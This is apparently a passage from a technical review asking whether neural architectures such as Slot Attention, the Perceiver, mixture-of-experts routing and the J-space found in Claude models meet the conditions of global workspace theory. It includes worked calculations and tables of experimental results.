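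Each slot forms a query, and each input forms a key and a value. As in a shared workspace, the scaled dot product of key and query gives the score sᵢⱼ of input i for slot j. A softmax then runs over the slots, separately for each input:

aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ e^(sᵢₗ)

Each input's weights across the slots therefore sum to 1. If an input scores 2 for slot A and 0 for slot B, its weight is 0.881 for A and 0.119 for B.

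The next step rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 for each slot:

wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₗ aₗⱼ

This time the sum runs over the inputs. Suppose a second input has scores of 3 and 4, which give weights of 0.269 for A and 0.731 for B. A's total is 0.881 + 0.269 = 1.150, so its final weights are 0.766 for the first input and 0.234 for the second. The slot's update is the weighted average of the inputs' values. A small recurrent network combines the update with the slot's old contents, and the new slots supply the queries for the next round. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

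Ordinary attention would apply the softmax over the inputs from the start, which changes who competes. The table compares the two methods.

| | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of inputs 1 and 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Softmax over slots, then rescaled over inputs | 0.766, 0.234 | 0.140, 0.860 |
| Softmax over inputs only | 0.269, 0.731 | 0.018, 0.982 |

With the softmax over inputs, both slots read mostly input 2. The inputs compete for influence on each slot, as modules do when they write to a shared workspace, and two slots can take in the same content. With the softmax over slots, when slot A gains a larger share of an input, slot B's share shrinks by the same amount. *Action-Slot* (2026) identifies this as the key difference from classical attention. This softmax also prevents the network from ignoring an input altogether, because each input's shares must add up to 1.

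Competition affects what goes into a slot, but even a slot that loses every input gets a full-sized update, because its shares are rescaled to sum to 1. If a third slot had received only 0.02 of the first input and 0.01 of the second, rescaling would turn these into weights of about 0.67 and 0.33.

### How well the slots separate objects

To train the slots without labels, Locatello and colleagues added a decoder that turns each slot into a partial image and a mask showing where that image belongs. The network combines the partial images, and training reduces the difference between the result and the original image. The researchers then compared the masks with the true outlines of the objects, using a score where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

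On CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six objects, Slot Attention scored 98.8. An earlier method, IODINE, scored the same but took about seven days to train, while Slot Attention took 24 hours on the same hardware. On Multi-dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, Slot Attention scored 91.3 and IODINE 76.7. When an ordinary feed-forward network produced the slots, the scores fell to 60.4 on CLEVR6 and 60.3 on Multi-dSprites. Slot Attention hardly depends on colour, since it still scored 98.5 on a greyscale version of CLEVR6.

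These scores exclude the background, and they measure the decoder's masks, so they may be partly due to the decoder. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the network without a decoder to predict the objects' properties, and the attention weights scored 78.0 on scenes with up to ten objects.

### Whether repetition makes the division sharper

In the pictures Locatello and colleagues examined, the first round still assigned parts of several objects to one slot, but by the second the slots had specialised in individual objects. Running more rounds than in training improved the separation further, especially in scenes with more objects.

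A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are (3, 0) and (0, 3), slots A and B start at (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5), scores are plain dot products, and each slot moves to its weighted average of the inputs after each round. A's share of the first input is then 64.6 per cent in the first round, 93.2 per cent in the second and 99.96 per cent in the third. A small initial advantage brings the slot closer to the input, which raises its next score, much as feedback amplifies a stimulus in ignition.

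But repetition can also make the division less distinct. If the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and everything else stays the same, A's share falls from 55.0 per cent to 52.5 and then 51.2. The scores are too close for the advantage to grow, and the two slots move towards the same average. In the full network, learned parameters set the scale of the scores, so the outcome depends on training.

Identical slots stay identical, because they form the same query and receive the same update. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a picture of two cats. Two identical queries for "cat" both return the average of the cats' positions, which may be a spot with no cat. The paper also cites an experiment with two objects and five slots, in which the three spare slots became nearly identical. If several new objects then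 appear in a video, all three spare slots can at best attach to the same one.

Their remedy adds a tiny amount of noise to the matching scores, then adjusts the scores in a few small steps to move each share closer to 0 or 1. It outperformed ordinary Slot Attention in every setting they tested, which suggests that the usual rounds divide the inputs too softly.

The rounds can also end with several slots sharing one object. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the slots' attention overlapped after the third round and merged the pairs that overlapped most. Their score was the average overlap between each real object and the predicted region that best overlapped it, with a maximum of 100. On MOVi-C, a set of synthetic scenes built from scanned objects, merging slots in a trained model raised the score from 42.4 to 44.5. Merging during training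 as well raised it to 48.4.

### Choosing the number of slots

Most versions fix the number of slots in advance, usually at the largest number of objects expected. Because every slot starts from the same distribution, the number can change later without retraining. Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven slots and ran it with eleven on more crowded scenes, where it still separated the objects well.

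Newer versions adjust the number of slots to each image. After the last round, *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) deletes slots whose average attention is close to zero. AdaSlot, an earlier method, adds a penalty for each slot in use. In *QASA*, Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that this penalty conflicts with the main training goal, because a network can reproduce an image more accurately with more slots.

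The method instead selects slots by quality, the share of a slot's total attention that falls on the patches it wins. A slot with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 on two patches it wins and 0.3 on one it loses has a quality of 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. During training, the method adds slots in order of quality until they account for 80 per cent of the image, and skips any slot that mostly repeats what the others already cover. In the finished model, all the slots compete and each patch goes entirely to the slot with the largest share, so the number of slots that win any patches varies from image to image.

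On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this method scored 36.7 on the same overlap measure, compared with 35.0 for SPOT, a strong method with a fixed number of slots. On MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene, SPOT did slightly better, at 40.1 against 39.1. The COCO model uses up to 33 slots, depending on the picture, so it doesn't have the narrow bottleneck that global workspace theory describes.

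### Reading a large input through a few vectors

Other networks also pass a large input through a few vectors, but they use ordinary attention, so the inputs compete softly and none is excluded. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a network for unordered sets, such as the points of a three-dimensional shape. A few learned vectors, called inducing points, attend to all the elements of the set, and the elements then attend to the results. Like a shared workspace, this takes far fewer comparisons than direct attention between all the elements.

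Soft attention can still concentrate on a single element. In a test where networks had to report the largest number in a set, Lee and colleagues' attention-based network had an average error of 0.21, compared with 2.13 for a network that averaged the elements and 0.14 for one with a built-in maximum.

The steps follow the same order as in the shared workspace, and every element again reads the result. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the inducing points, unlike the slots of a shared workspace, don't change after training, so the bottleneck can't adapt to a new input.

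The 2021 paper *Perceiver* applies a similar bottleneck to inputs with hundreds of thousands of elements, such as images and sound. It uses cross-attention, in which a small set of vectors called the latent array supplies the queries and the input supplies the keys and values. The latent vectors then attend to each other, and the network can repeat both steps. With 100,000 inputs and 500 latent vectors, each cross-attention step takes 50 million comparisons, while self-attention among the inputs would take 10 billion. A later version, Perceiver IO, adds a query that describes the desired output and reads the answer from the latent array.

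### Is the Perceiver a global workspace?

Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, argue that the Perceiver functions as a global workspace, although its designers had other aims. They derive four requirements from global workspace theory. A workspace must handle a changing set of modules, select information from them, maintain that information over time and manipulate it. Cross-attention meets the first two requirements, because it accepts modules in any number or order and can give some of them very little weight. The latent array carries information from one time step to the next, and attention among the latent vectors can transform that information.

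To test this, the researchers built a small Perceiver with four visual modules, one for each quarter of an image, and a motor module for its answers. They compared it with versions that replaced cross-attention with ordinary feed-forward layers, removed attention between the latent vectors, or did both. In the two-back task, the network received a series of digits and had to name the one from two steps earlier. After training, the researchers moved the digits to another quarter of the image or added a fainter digit as a distractor. In cue recall, the network had to remember which quarters were marked and give the sum, minimum or maximum of the digits that appeared there. The table shows the share of correct answers.

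| Network | Two-back | Digits moved | Distractor added | Cue recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Perceiver | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| No attention among latent vectors | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| No cross-attention | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Cross-attention clearly helps when the digits move. The evidence that a workspace also needs attention among its latent vectors is weaker. Juliani and colleagues write that only the full Perceiver performed above chance on cue recall, which tests all four requirements together, but their results table gives 0.56 for both the full Perceiver and the version without attention among the latent vectors. On the simpler task of naming the current digit despite a distractor, the version without this attention scored 0.91 and the full Perceiver scored 0.74.

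The philosopher David Chalmers was sympathetic to their argument. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), he considered the objection that language models lack a global workspace and replied that developers could add one. He cited Juliani and colleagues as an example, and wrote that Perceiver IO "already arguably has" a global workspace. He also doubted that an artificial system needs a narrow workspace, since it might be able to make large amounts of information available to many subsystems at once. But he mentioned the Perceiver only in passing and did not examine how its contents reach other modules.

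The main objection to treating Perceiver IO's latent array as a global workspace is that its contents don't reach all the modules. Perceiver IO can produce several kinds of output, but the query specifies one kind on each run, so only one output module acts on the contents of the array. The input modules generally receive nothing back. The network can take in only as many successive inputs as it has cross-attention layers, and then has to start afresh for a new task.

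Juliani and colleagues' network avoids part of this objection. It runs over many time steps and at each step reads out both an answer and a reconstruction of the image. But its visual modules are quarters of an image that a single convolutional network has already processed, so they are hardly separate specialists. Juliani and colleagues also define broadcast differently from Shanahan. They describe it as sending information to the modules that are relevant in the context, and a query for a single output can meet that definition. Shanahan's definition requires the information to reach the losing specialists too, so such a query can't meet it.

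Slot Attention is even further from a broadcast, because its decoder handles each slot separately and the inputs never attend to the slots. In the Set Transformer, every element attends to the result, but the elements all pass through the same layers, so none has a specialised function. A network can therefore have a few slots, and competition over what goes into them, without separate modules to receive the result.

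## Whether what wins is broadcast

A top-k step produces winners, but it doesn't necessarily broadcast anything. A short argument suggests that expert routing doesn't:

1. A workspace makes the winning content available to all the specialised processors, including those that lost.
2. A router selects processors. The content is the token, which is already in the network and has no rivals in the contest.
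3. The experts that the router rejects never receive the token in that layer.

Winning therefore gives an expert a task, and the selection itself broadcasts nothing.

The language model *Qwen3-30B-A3B*, for example, has 48 layers, each with 128 experts, and 8 experts in each layer process each token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains that only the selected experts run and that the other 120 contribute neither outputs nor scores to the layer's result. The router scores every expert, but it uses its own parameters and passes nothing to the experts it rejects. The eight selected experts don't receive each other's results either, because the layer combines their outputs only after they have finished.

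Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, make a similar argument about current frontier models. They accept that mixture-of-experts models have the specialised parts the theory requires, but they argue that these models lack its other requirement, a workspace of limited capacity that admits one content and sends it back to the specialists. A router that selects experts separately for each token does not provide this workspace.

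They also object that all the experts share a single representational space, whereas the theory's modules represent information in their own ways. But a common format makes it easier for many processors to read the same information, so it could help a workspace as much as count against one. The more serious problem is that the layer admits no content, which follows from its design and doesn't need an experiment to establish.

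### The objection from the residual stream

The best objection to this argument is that the layer adds an expert's output to the token's residual stream, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a shared communication channel. An output from layer 10 of the Qwen model is therefore available to the 38 layers above it, both at the same token and, through attention, at every later token. If broadcasting means making information available to many processors, this looks like a broadcast, and the expert had to win a slot to contribute to it.

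Outputs that never competed are just as available to later layers as those that won, because shared experts and ordinary feed-forward networks add theirs to the same residual stream. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) checked this addition numerically in two Granite models with routed experts and found that the layer's output enters the stream exactly as it would in a model without them. Tokens that an expert dropped or a block skipped also stay in the stream, where later layers can still read them.

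In the theory, by contrast, whether information is available depends on whether it wins the competition. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* gives the example of people who count basketball passes and fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Information about the gorilla may lose the competition and never enter the workspace, in which case the observer can't report it.

The router chooses experts before any of them has produced a result, so no finished content loses the contest. A defender of routing could answer that winning still matters because a rejected expert's output never reaches the stream, but this is true only because the rejected expert has no output. Similarly, an editor who assigns a story to one of two reporters hasn't withheld the other's article from readers, because that article doesn't exist. In the gorilla example, by contrast, the brain may well process the gorilla's shape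 and movement, and this information then remains local.

The residual stream also can't carry a result back to the experts that lost. In any layer, attention can retrieve only the representations of earlier tokens that earlier layers computed. The experts in layer 10 therefore can't receive what other experts in that layer wrote, even when the model processes later tokens. A result can reach them only through the text, when the model writes a word that then enters the first layer as a new token.

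Access is also uneven in the 38 layers above, where only 304 of the 4,864 experts process any one token. Other experts may receive part of that token's information when later tokens attend to it.

This reply refutes the claim that routing broadcasts its winners, but it leaves open whether a transformer broadcasts in some other way. The residual stream is a common channel, and the choice of experts affects what it carries. Because the stream carries nearly everything the network computes, the whole stream can hardly be a limited-capacity workspace. A small part of it might be, if many more components read that part than read the rest.

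### All modules or enough of them

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) compares several published views on how many modules must receive a content before it counts as broadcast. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) require the workspace to make its contents available to all modules. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai (2021) set a similar condition, requiring the system to copy the selected module's content into the workspace and immediately send it to all the other modules. Juliani and colleagues, who argued that the Perceiver is a global workspace, require only that the workspace can interact with a changing set of modules.

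Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the strong condition with a thought experiment. They imagine a conscious system whose workspace sends its contents to every module, then add one module that can send information to the workspace but can't receive any. The system now fails the strong condition, but they find it implausible that adding a module would make it unconscious.

They also consider what a workspace is useful for. It helps a system pick out important information, form a coherent picture, coordinate its modules and correct its errors. None of these benefits seems to require sending the contents back to every input module. Their own condition requires the workspace to broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules.

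The thought experiment concerns phenomenal consciousness, but it applies at least as well to access consciousness. Adding a module that receives nothing doesn't make information less available to the others. But the thought experiment doesn't establish how many receivers are enough. If we turned the modules into pure senders one by one, eventually none would receive the contents and there would be no broadcast. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give no number at which the condition fails.

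Dehaene and Naccache define broadcasting as sending information to all "receiving processors". This definition allows for a module that only sends, but it needs an independent account of which processors should receive. Otherwise, one could claim that any system broadcasts by declaring that the processors left out were never receivers.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own proposed design meets the weak condition but fails the strong one. It is a language agent, a program that uses a language model to perceive, plan and act, with separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A function selects 50 representations from these modules. The ten most salient perceptions always get places, and the other 40 places go to beliefs, desires and plans, ranked by importance, relevance and recency. The workspace processes the selected representations and sends the results to the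 belief module and the desire-and-plan module, but sends nothing to the perception module.

The selection in this design is a form of top-k, so using top-k doesn't rule out a workspace. But the candidates here are contents, and modules can receive contents that other modules supplied. The design is a proposal, and no experiment shows how well it would work.

The shared workspace of Goyal and colleagues meets both conditions, because every module, including those that failed to write, receives at least a little from each slot. Their language model has a separate workspace at each position, so the strong condition holds only among modules at the same position.

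Winning also matters more in this design than in the residual stream. Under hard competition, the winning modules' content becomes available to every module, while a losing module's content is unavailable to the others at that stage.

A mixture-of-experts layer fails the strong condition because most of its experts never receive the token. If the Qwen model used all 128 experts, every expert would receive every token, as in the classical mixtures of 1991, but the network still wouldn't have selected one content from several. The layer also fails the weak condition because its router selects among processors rather than contents, and a larger k wouldn't change that.

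### Sending undecided tokens to every expert

GW-MoE, a training method that Wu and colleagues based on global workspace theory, adds a broadcast to expert routing. It is meant for tokens to which the router gives nearly equal scores across all the experts. The choice of experts is then close to arbitrary, and the token may not reach the one that has learned the information required to process it.

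They measure the router's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −Σᵢ gᵢ log gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the weight the router gives expert i, and the sum runs over all experts. The entropy is 0 if one expert has all the weight and log N if N experts share it equally. With natural logarithms, the maximum for eight experts is 2.079. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at a level that roughly 5 per cent of tokens exceed in the original model. For JetMoE-8B, which selects two of eight experts, this gave a threshold of 2.0.

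In the earlier routing example, softmax turns the eight scores into weights with an entropy of 1.76. This is below the threshold, so only experts 2 and 6 process the token. If every score were a tenth as large, the entropy would be 2.076 and all eight experts would process the token. The layer would then multiply each expert's output by its weight and add up the results.

The method sends tokens to all the experts only during fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. The finished model sends every token to its top k experts as usual, so it runs no slower. A cap on how many tokens in each batch go to all the experts limits the extra work, and fine-tuning was about 6 to 13 per cent slower on the three tasks timed.

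An experiment on JetMoE supports the idea that routers select experts poorly for tokens with high routing entropy. Wu and colleagues replaced the last-layer router's selections for these tokens with random ones, and average performance improved on all three tests. When they did the same for an equal share of tokens chosen without regard to entropy, performance fell.

The table compares GW-MoE with ordinary fine-tuning. Switch-Base-8 is a smaller model that selects one of eight experts. Higher scores are better, but the tests use different measures.

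| Test | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | GW-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average of eight language tasks | Switch-Base-8 | 83.32 | 83.85 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | Switch-Base-8 | 83.35 | 83.52 |
| Quoref, questions about who or what a word refers to | Switch-Base-8 | 25.97 | 26.56 |
| DialogSum, summaries of conversations | Switch-Base-8 | 24.06 | 24.34 |
| ARC Challenge, common-sense reasoning | JetMoE-8B | 48.9 | 49.5 |
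| GSM8K, mathematics | JetMoE-8B | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| HumanEval, programming | JetMoE-8B | 30.5 | 32.3 |

The differences all favour GW-MoE but are small. Most of the gain on GLUE comes from one task, RTE, where the score rose from 67.10 to 70.49. The average gain on the other seven tasks was only 0.13 points, and scores on two of them fell slightly.

A second test, with random routing, gives better evidence that the method works as Wu and colleagues intended. They fine-tuned Switch-Base-8 on SQuAD, then sent the tokens with uncertain routing to randomly chosen experts in every layer. The model with ordinary fine-tuning lost 3.07 points, while the GW-MoE model lost only 0.78. Several experts had apparently learned to process these tokens, so the choice of expert mattered less.

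GW-MoE, however, reverses the global workspace's relation between winning and broadcasting. It sends a token to all the experts when no expert stands out, and otherwise only to the winning experts. Wu and colleagues treat the tokens as competitors and write that tokens that have clear winners can't compete for the right to broadcast themselves. On that reading, the competitors are contents, as the theory requires. But the remaining tokens hardly compete with each other, since all of them go to every expert unless the batch reaches its cap.

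The broadcast also ends when fine-tuning ends. It leaves similar knowledge in several experts, but the finished model doesn't make any token available to all the experts in a layer.

### A widely read part of the residual stream

A language model could have a workspace that doesn't depend on routing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and confirmed key results in two other Claude models. They started with representations the model could put into words, because being able to report something is a standard sign of conscious access in people. They then tested whether these representations had the other properties of a workspace.

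Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the stream at the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Here h(layer) is the stream at the layer under study, h(final) is the stream at the last layer, and the fraction is the rate at which each entry of h(final) changes with each entry of h(layer). Multiplying J by the vector the model uses to score a word as its next output gives a direction in the stream for that word. On average, moving the stream in this direction makes the model more likely to output the word, now or later.

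Suppose the stream has only two entries. On average, raising the first entry by 1 raises the first final entry by 1, and raising the second entry by 1 raises the two final entries by 0.5 and 2. If the output vector for "spider" is (1, 1), its direction at this layer is (1, 2.5). A stream of (0.4, 0.2) then scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 for "spider", and a stream of (−0.5, 0.2) scores −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The averaging matters because a representation might lead to a word in one text without being generally ready for report.

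Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of the stream that a small number of these directions can describe. The J-space holds little meaningful content in the first third of the network. It behaves like a workspace from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers, and then mostly represents the next word.

#### How much it holds

To measure capacity, the researchers approximated each stream vector as a sum of word directions, adding directions until another one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, they typically stopped at about 25. Together these directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the stream, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

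The 25 active words may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. In another experiment, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers checked which of them ranked among the top 25 in the J-space at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present across all the workspace layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The model evidently represented the category, and the individual words became active with it. When the list moved on to a new category, the old one disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

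Dehaene and Naccache compare the 25 words with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. They suggest that many of the words describe aspects of one object or scene, and that the contents may be closer to a single state of mind. If so, the J-space is much closer to the theory's bottleneck than one would expect from the number 25.

But the limit applies separately at each token position. After a list has moved from animals to colours, later tokens can still attend to the positions where the animals were active. A person has no such complete record of what was in mind a few moments ago. Displacement from the J-space therefore doesn't make information unavailable the way losing the competition does in global workspace theory.

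#### How widely the network reads it

The main evidence for broadcasting is how the J-space is connected to the rest of the network. Gurnee and colleagues fed vectors of equal length into the next layer's feed-forward step and measured the size of the output. In the workspace layers, word directions produced outputs roughly ten times as large as random directions, while the directions in which single neurons write to the stream had about the same effect as random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

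Information also has to travel between tokens. Attention heads, the parallel units in an attention step, carry it. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of heads in the workspace layers that copied word directions most strongly and accurately, and switched them off. In the layers where this had the greatest effect, 67 per cent of the top 25 J-space words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off the same number of random heads. In a separate test, they inserted a concept into the J-space and asked the model what it had detected. Switching off the selected heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off the random heads didn't lower it.

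Another experiment tested whether different operations use the same representation. When the direction for "France" was replaced with the one for "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the answer for the new concept 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Several operations can therefore use a single representation, though not reliably for every kind of concept.

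Some of the strong connections may arise because the researchers looked for directions with a large average effect on the model's output, and layers on the way to the output are likely to amplify such directions. As a check, the researchers rotated all the word directions together, which preserved their geometry, and found no comparable set of attention heads that relayed the rotated directions. The France experiment is also less vulnerable to this problem, because each question required a different answer from the same replacement.

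*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects to the whole method and calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. That would be a serious problem for a claim that Claude has experiences, but it matters less for the claim about broadcasting, because other researchers can measure the same connections and could find them weak. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited.

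#### Which condition it meets

The J-space probably meets the weak condition for broadcasting, because many components read it and several kinds of operation can use the same content. It can't meet the strong condition if every layer's components count as modules, because information in a middle layer doesn't reach earlier layers within a single pass through the network. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) accepts the J-space as a workspace within a single pass, with all-or-none transitions and depth in place of time. But it points out that this doesn't establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require.

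It is also unclear what the modules are, because Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate, specialised modules. The strong condition therefore has no definite list of receivers to check. The shared workspace has such a list by design, whereas the J-space emerged during training and nobody specified what should write to it or read from it.

Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space without reference to any router. The Jacobian lens needs only the residual stream and the model's output vocabulary, so researchers can apply it to transformers with or without experts. Gurnee and colleagues arrived at the figure of 25 by analysing the stream afterwards. They identified no step at which the model scores candidates and keeps 25 of them, so the figure is different from the k in top-k selection.

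Researchers don't yet know what determines which contents enter the J-space. The task matters, since number words appeared there when the model had to report a line's character count but not when it only had to break the line in the right place. In a model with mixture-of-experts layers, a router could affect entry by selecting an expert that writes in one of the word directions. The router would only choose which expert writes, and the content would become widely available because so many components read that direction.

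## Whether the broadcast is used

In global workspace theory, a broadcast has to affect what the receiving modules compute. For Dehaene and Naccache, its purpose is to let any processor "read it and act on it". In a shared workspace, every module reads the slots, but the design doesn't determine whether this affects what the module computes.

Researchers had already found this problem in software agents that learn to communicate. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play simple games in which they could send each other messages. Sometimes an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. Most of the measures then in use would have counted this as communication, because they tested whether messages carried information, not whether anyone responded.

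### One transplanted message, three possible answers

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu developed a test for whether a module ignores a message, passes it on, or combines it with information the module already holds.

Suppose a source module stores who holds each object, and a receiver module stores where each person is. The receiver must answer "Where is the football?" The source might send "Jeff", and the receiver might then look up Jeff's location. But if the source also has access to people's locations, it might compute the whole answer and send "room", which the receiver only has to repeat. According to He and Wu, global workspace theory describes the first kind of computation, in which the receiver combines a message with its own memory.

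To find out which of these happens, they use two inputs. In the original input, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. The donor input puts Bill in the kitchen with the football. They run the network on the original input but replace the source's message with the one it wrote for the donor input. The answer depends on what the receiver does with the transplanted message:

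- If it ignores the message, it answers "room", as before.
- If it passes on the source's answer, it says "kitchen".
- If it combines the message with its own memory, it looks up Bill and answers "hospital".

"Hospital" is the wrong answer to both inputs, so the network can hardly produce it without using information from both.

Accuracy can't distinguish passing on from combining, because both give the right answer, "room", when nobody intervenes in the network. Ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what fails, can't distinguish them either, because the receiver needs the source's message in both cases and fails when the channel is off.

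Even an ordinary transplant can give an ambiguous result. If the donor input differed only in who held the football, Bill would be in the hospital in both inputs, so a receiver that passed on the source's answer and one that looked up Bill's location would both output "hospital".

He and Wu first checked the test on four small networks, two designed so that they could only pass on an answer and two designed so that they had to combine information. All four answered every question correctly with the channel on and did much worse with it off. The transplant identified the right method in all 4,096 cases.

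### A language model built around a broadcast

They then applied the test to AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters that they built for the purpose. Each input describes four objects, four people and four places. One module reads only the records of who holds what, and another reads only the records of where people are. Two other modules read no records and only compete.

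The network runs four rounds for every token of its answer. In each round, the two reading modules form queries from their own states, the question and the current broadcast, and use them to look up records. All four modules then write a message of 640 numbers. The next broadcast is

b = Σᵢ πᵢ mᵢ

where mᵢ is a candidate's message, πᵢ is its softmax weight, and the sum runs over the four modules and a null option whose message is zero. The competition is therefore soft. Every module receives the same broadcast, so what one module finds in its records can change what another looks up in the next round.

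The part of the network that produces the words has no direct access to the broadcast. Its inputs are the question, the answer so far, and the receiver's final state and last lookup, so a message can affect the answer only through the receiver. The only training targets were the correct final answers, so nothing specified what the messages should contain.

### How the receiver uses a message

He and Wu trained four such models, which correctly answered 98 per cent of 2,048 test questions that required both memories. Setting the broadcast to zero reduced their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, to between 21 and 27 per cent. The best possible guesses from the receiver's memory alone would have been right about 46 to 53 per cent of the time, so the models had come to depend on the broadcast more than the design required. On questions that needed only one memory, setting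 the broadcast to zero reduced accuracy by at most 2.3 points.

The researchers then transplanted only the message the source wrote in the third round. The models gave the combined answer ("hospital" in the example) in 97.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the transplant. They gave the donor's answer in 1.0 per cent of cases and kept the original answer in 0.7 per cent. As a control, the researchers transplanted the message from the fourth round, which no module reads, and no outputs changed.

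The broadcast could affect the receiver in two ways. It could change the queries with which the receiver searches its memory, or it could change the receiver's state directly. Two further tests separated these routes:

- In the restoration test, the researchers kept the transplanted message but put back the receiver's original queries. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.
- In the installation test, they kept the original message but inserted the queries that the transplant had produced. The output matched that of the full transplant in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

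The message therefore works almost entirely by changing what the receiver looks up. In the football example, the receiver searches for Bill instead of Jeff. Random changes of the same size to the queries preserved 93 to 97 per cent of the transplant's effect, so disturbing the queries isn't enough to restore the original answer. When the researchers inserted queries for a third person, Cara, the models gave the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases.

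In these models, all four modules receive the broadcast, but only one has to answer each question. He and Wu therefore trained a variant with one source and three receivers, which store people's locations, colours and access rights. A single transplanted message produced the right combined answer at all three receivers in 84 per cent of 1,024 trials, against 3 per cent without it. The models normally answered all three questions correctly in 85 per cent of trials, so the transplant worked almost as often as it could.

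The three-receiver variant is the best evidence in these experiments that modules can use a broadcast as the theory describes, because each receiver used the same message to retrieve a different fact from its own memory. However, the theory involves far more than three processors.

### Models that ignore or pass on the message

A network can have a competition and a broadcast but hardly use them. He and Wu built another model with four modules, four rounds, a competition with a null option, and a broadcast to every module. In this model, a single module read all the records, and the part that produced the words could read the workspace directly. The model learned to answer questions about short stories in which people move around and pick things up.

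Two models of this kind answered every test question correctly. Zeroing the broadcast that the modules received changed none of 2,048 outputs. Zeroing everything they received from the workspace, including a separate slot that held the question, still left 2,017 answers correct. The module with all the records did both steps of the reasoning itself, so nothing had to pass from one module to another. But the workspace did carry information to the output stage, and zeroing it there made 405 answers wrong.

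He and Wu trace this to the two design differences, which let information bypass the broadcast. But giving one module all the facts is not enough on its own to make a model bypass it. When they let AFGW's receiver read both memories, it could have answered alone but still used the broadcast. Those models answered 2,002 of 2,048 questions correctly with the workspace on and 458 with it off. The story models also had a different task and a different starting point for training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

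Training data can determine whether a receiver passes on a message or combines it with its own records. In another experiment, the researchers trained two models with the same design, in which the source could read both memories. For one model, they scrambled the receiver's records in every training question that needed both kinds of fact, so only the source could work out the answer. They left the other model's records intact. They then gave both models the same test, with all records intact.

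| | Receiver's records scrambled in training | Records intact in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 512 | 511 | 512 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 45 | 121 |
| Donor's answer after the transplant | 511 | 0 |
| Combined answer after the transplant | 0 | 512 |

The model trained on scrambled records passes on the source's answer, while the other combines the message with its own memory. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, and both fail without the workspace. In an ordinary transplant on another 512 questions, both gave the donor's answer every time. Scrambling the records in only a quarter of the relevant training questions made four other models pass on answers in 428 to 512 of 512 cases.

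Under global workspace theory, a receiver can sometimes just pass on a message. When people report what they see, the processors that produce speech put broadcast content into words, which is close to passing it on. But if every receiver did only that, the source would do all the processing and the specialists would add nothing to it.

### Removing the competition

If the competition were necessary for the broadcast to be used, a model without it should fail these tests. He and Wu trained four versions of AFGW in which the four modules and the null option each had a fixed weight of 1/5, so the modules never competed, even early in training. The table compares these versions with the four main models on the same 2,048 questions. The query-test row counts the changed outputs for which both the restoration and installation tests succeeded.

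| | Learned weights | Weights fixed at 1/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2,006 | 2,001 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 488 | 495 |
| Combined answers without a transplant | 9 | 15 |
| Combined answers, one message transplanted | 1,990 | 1,835 |
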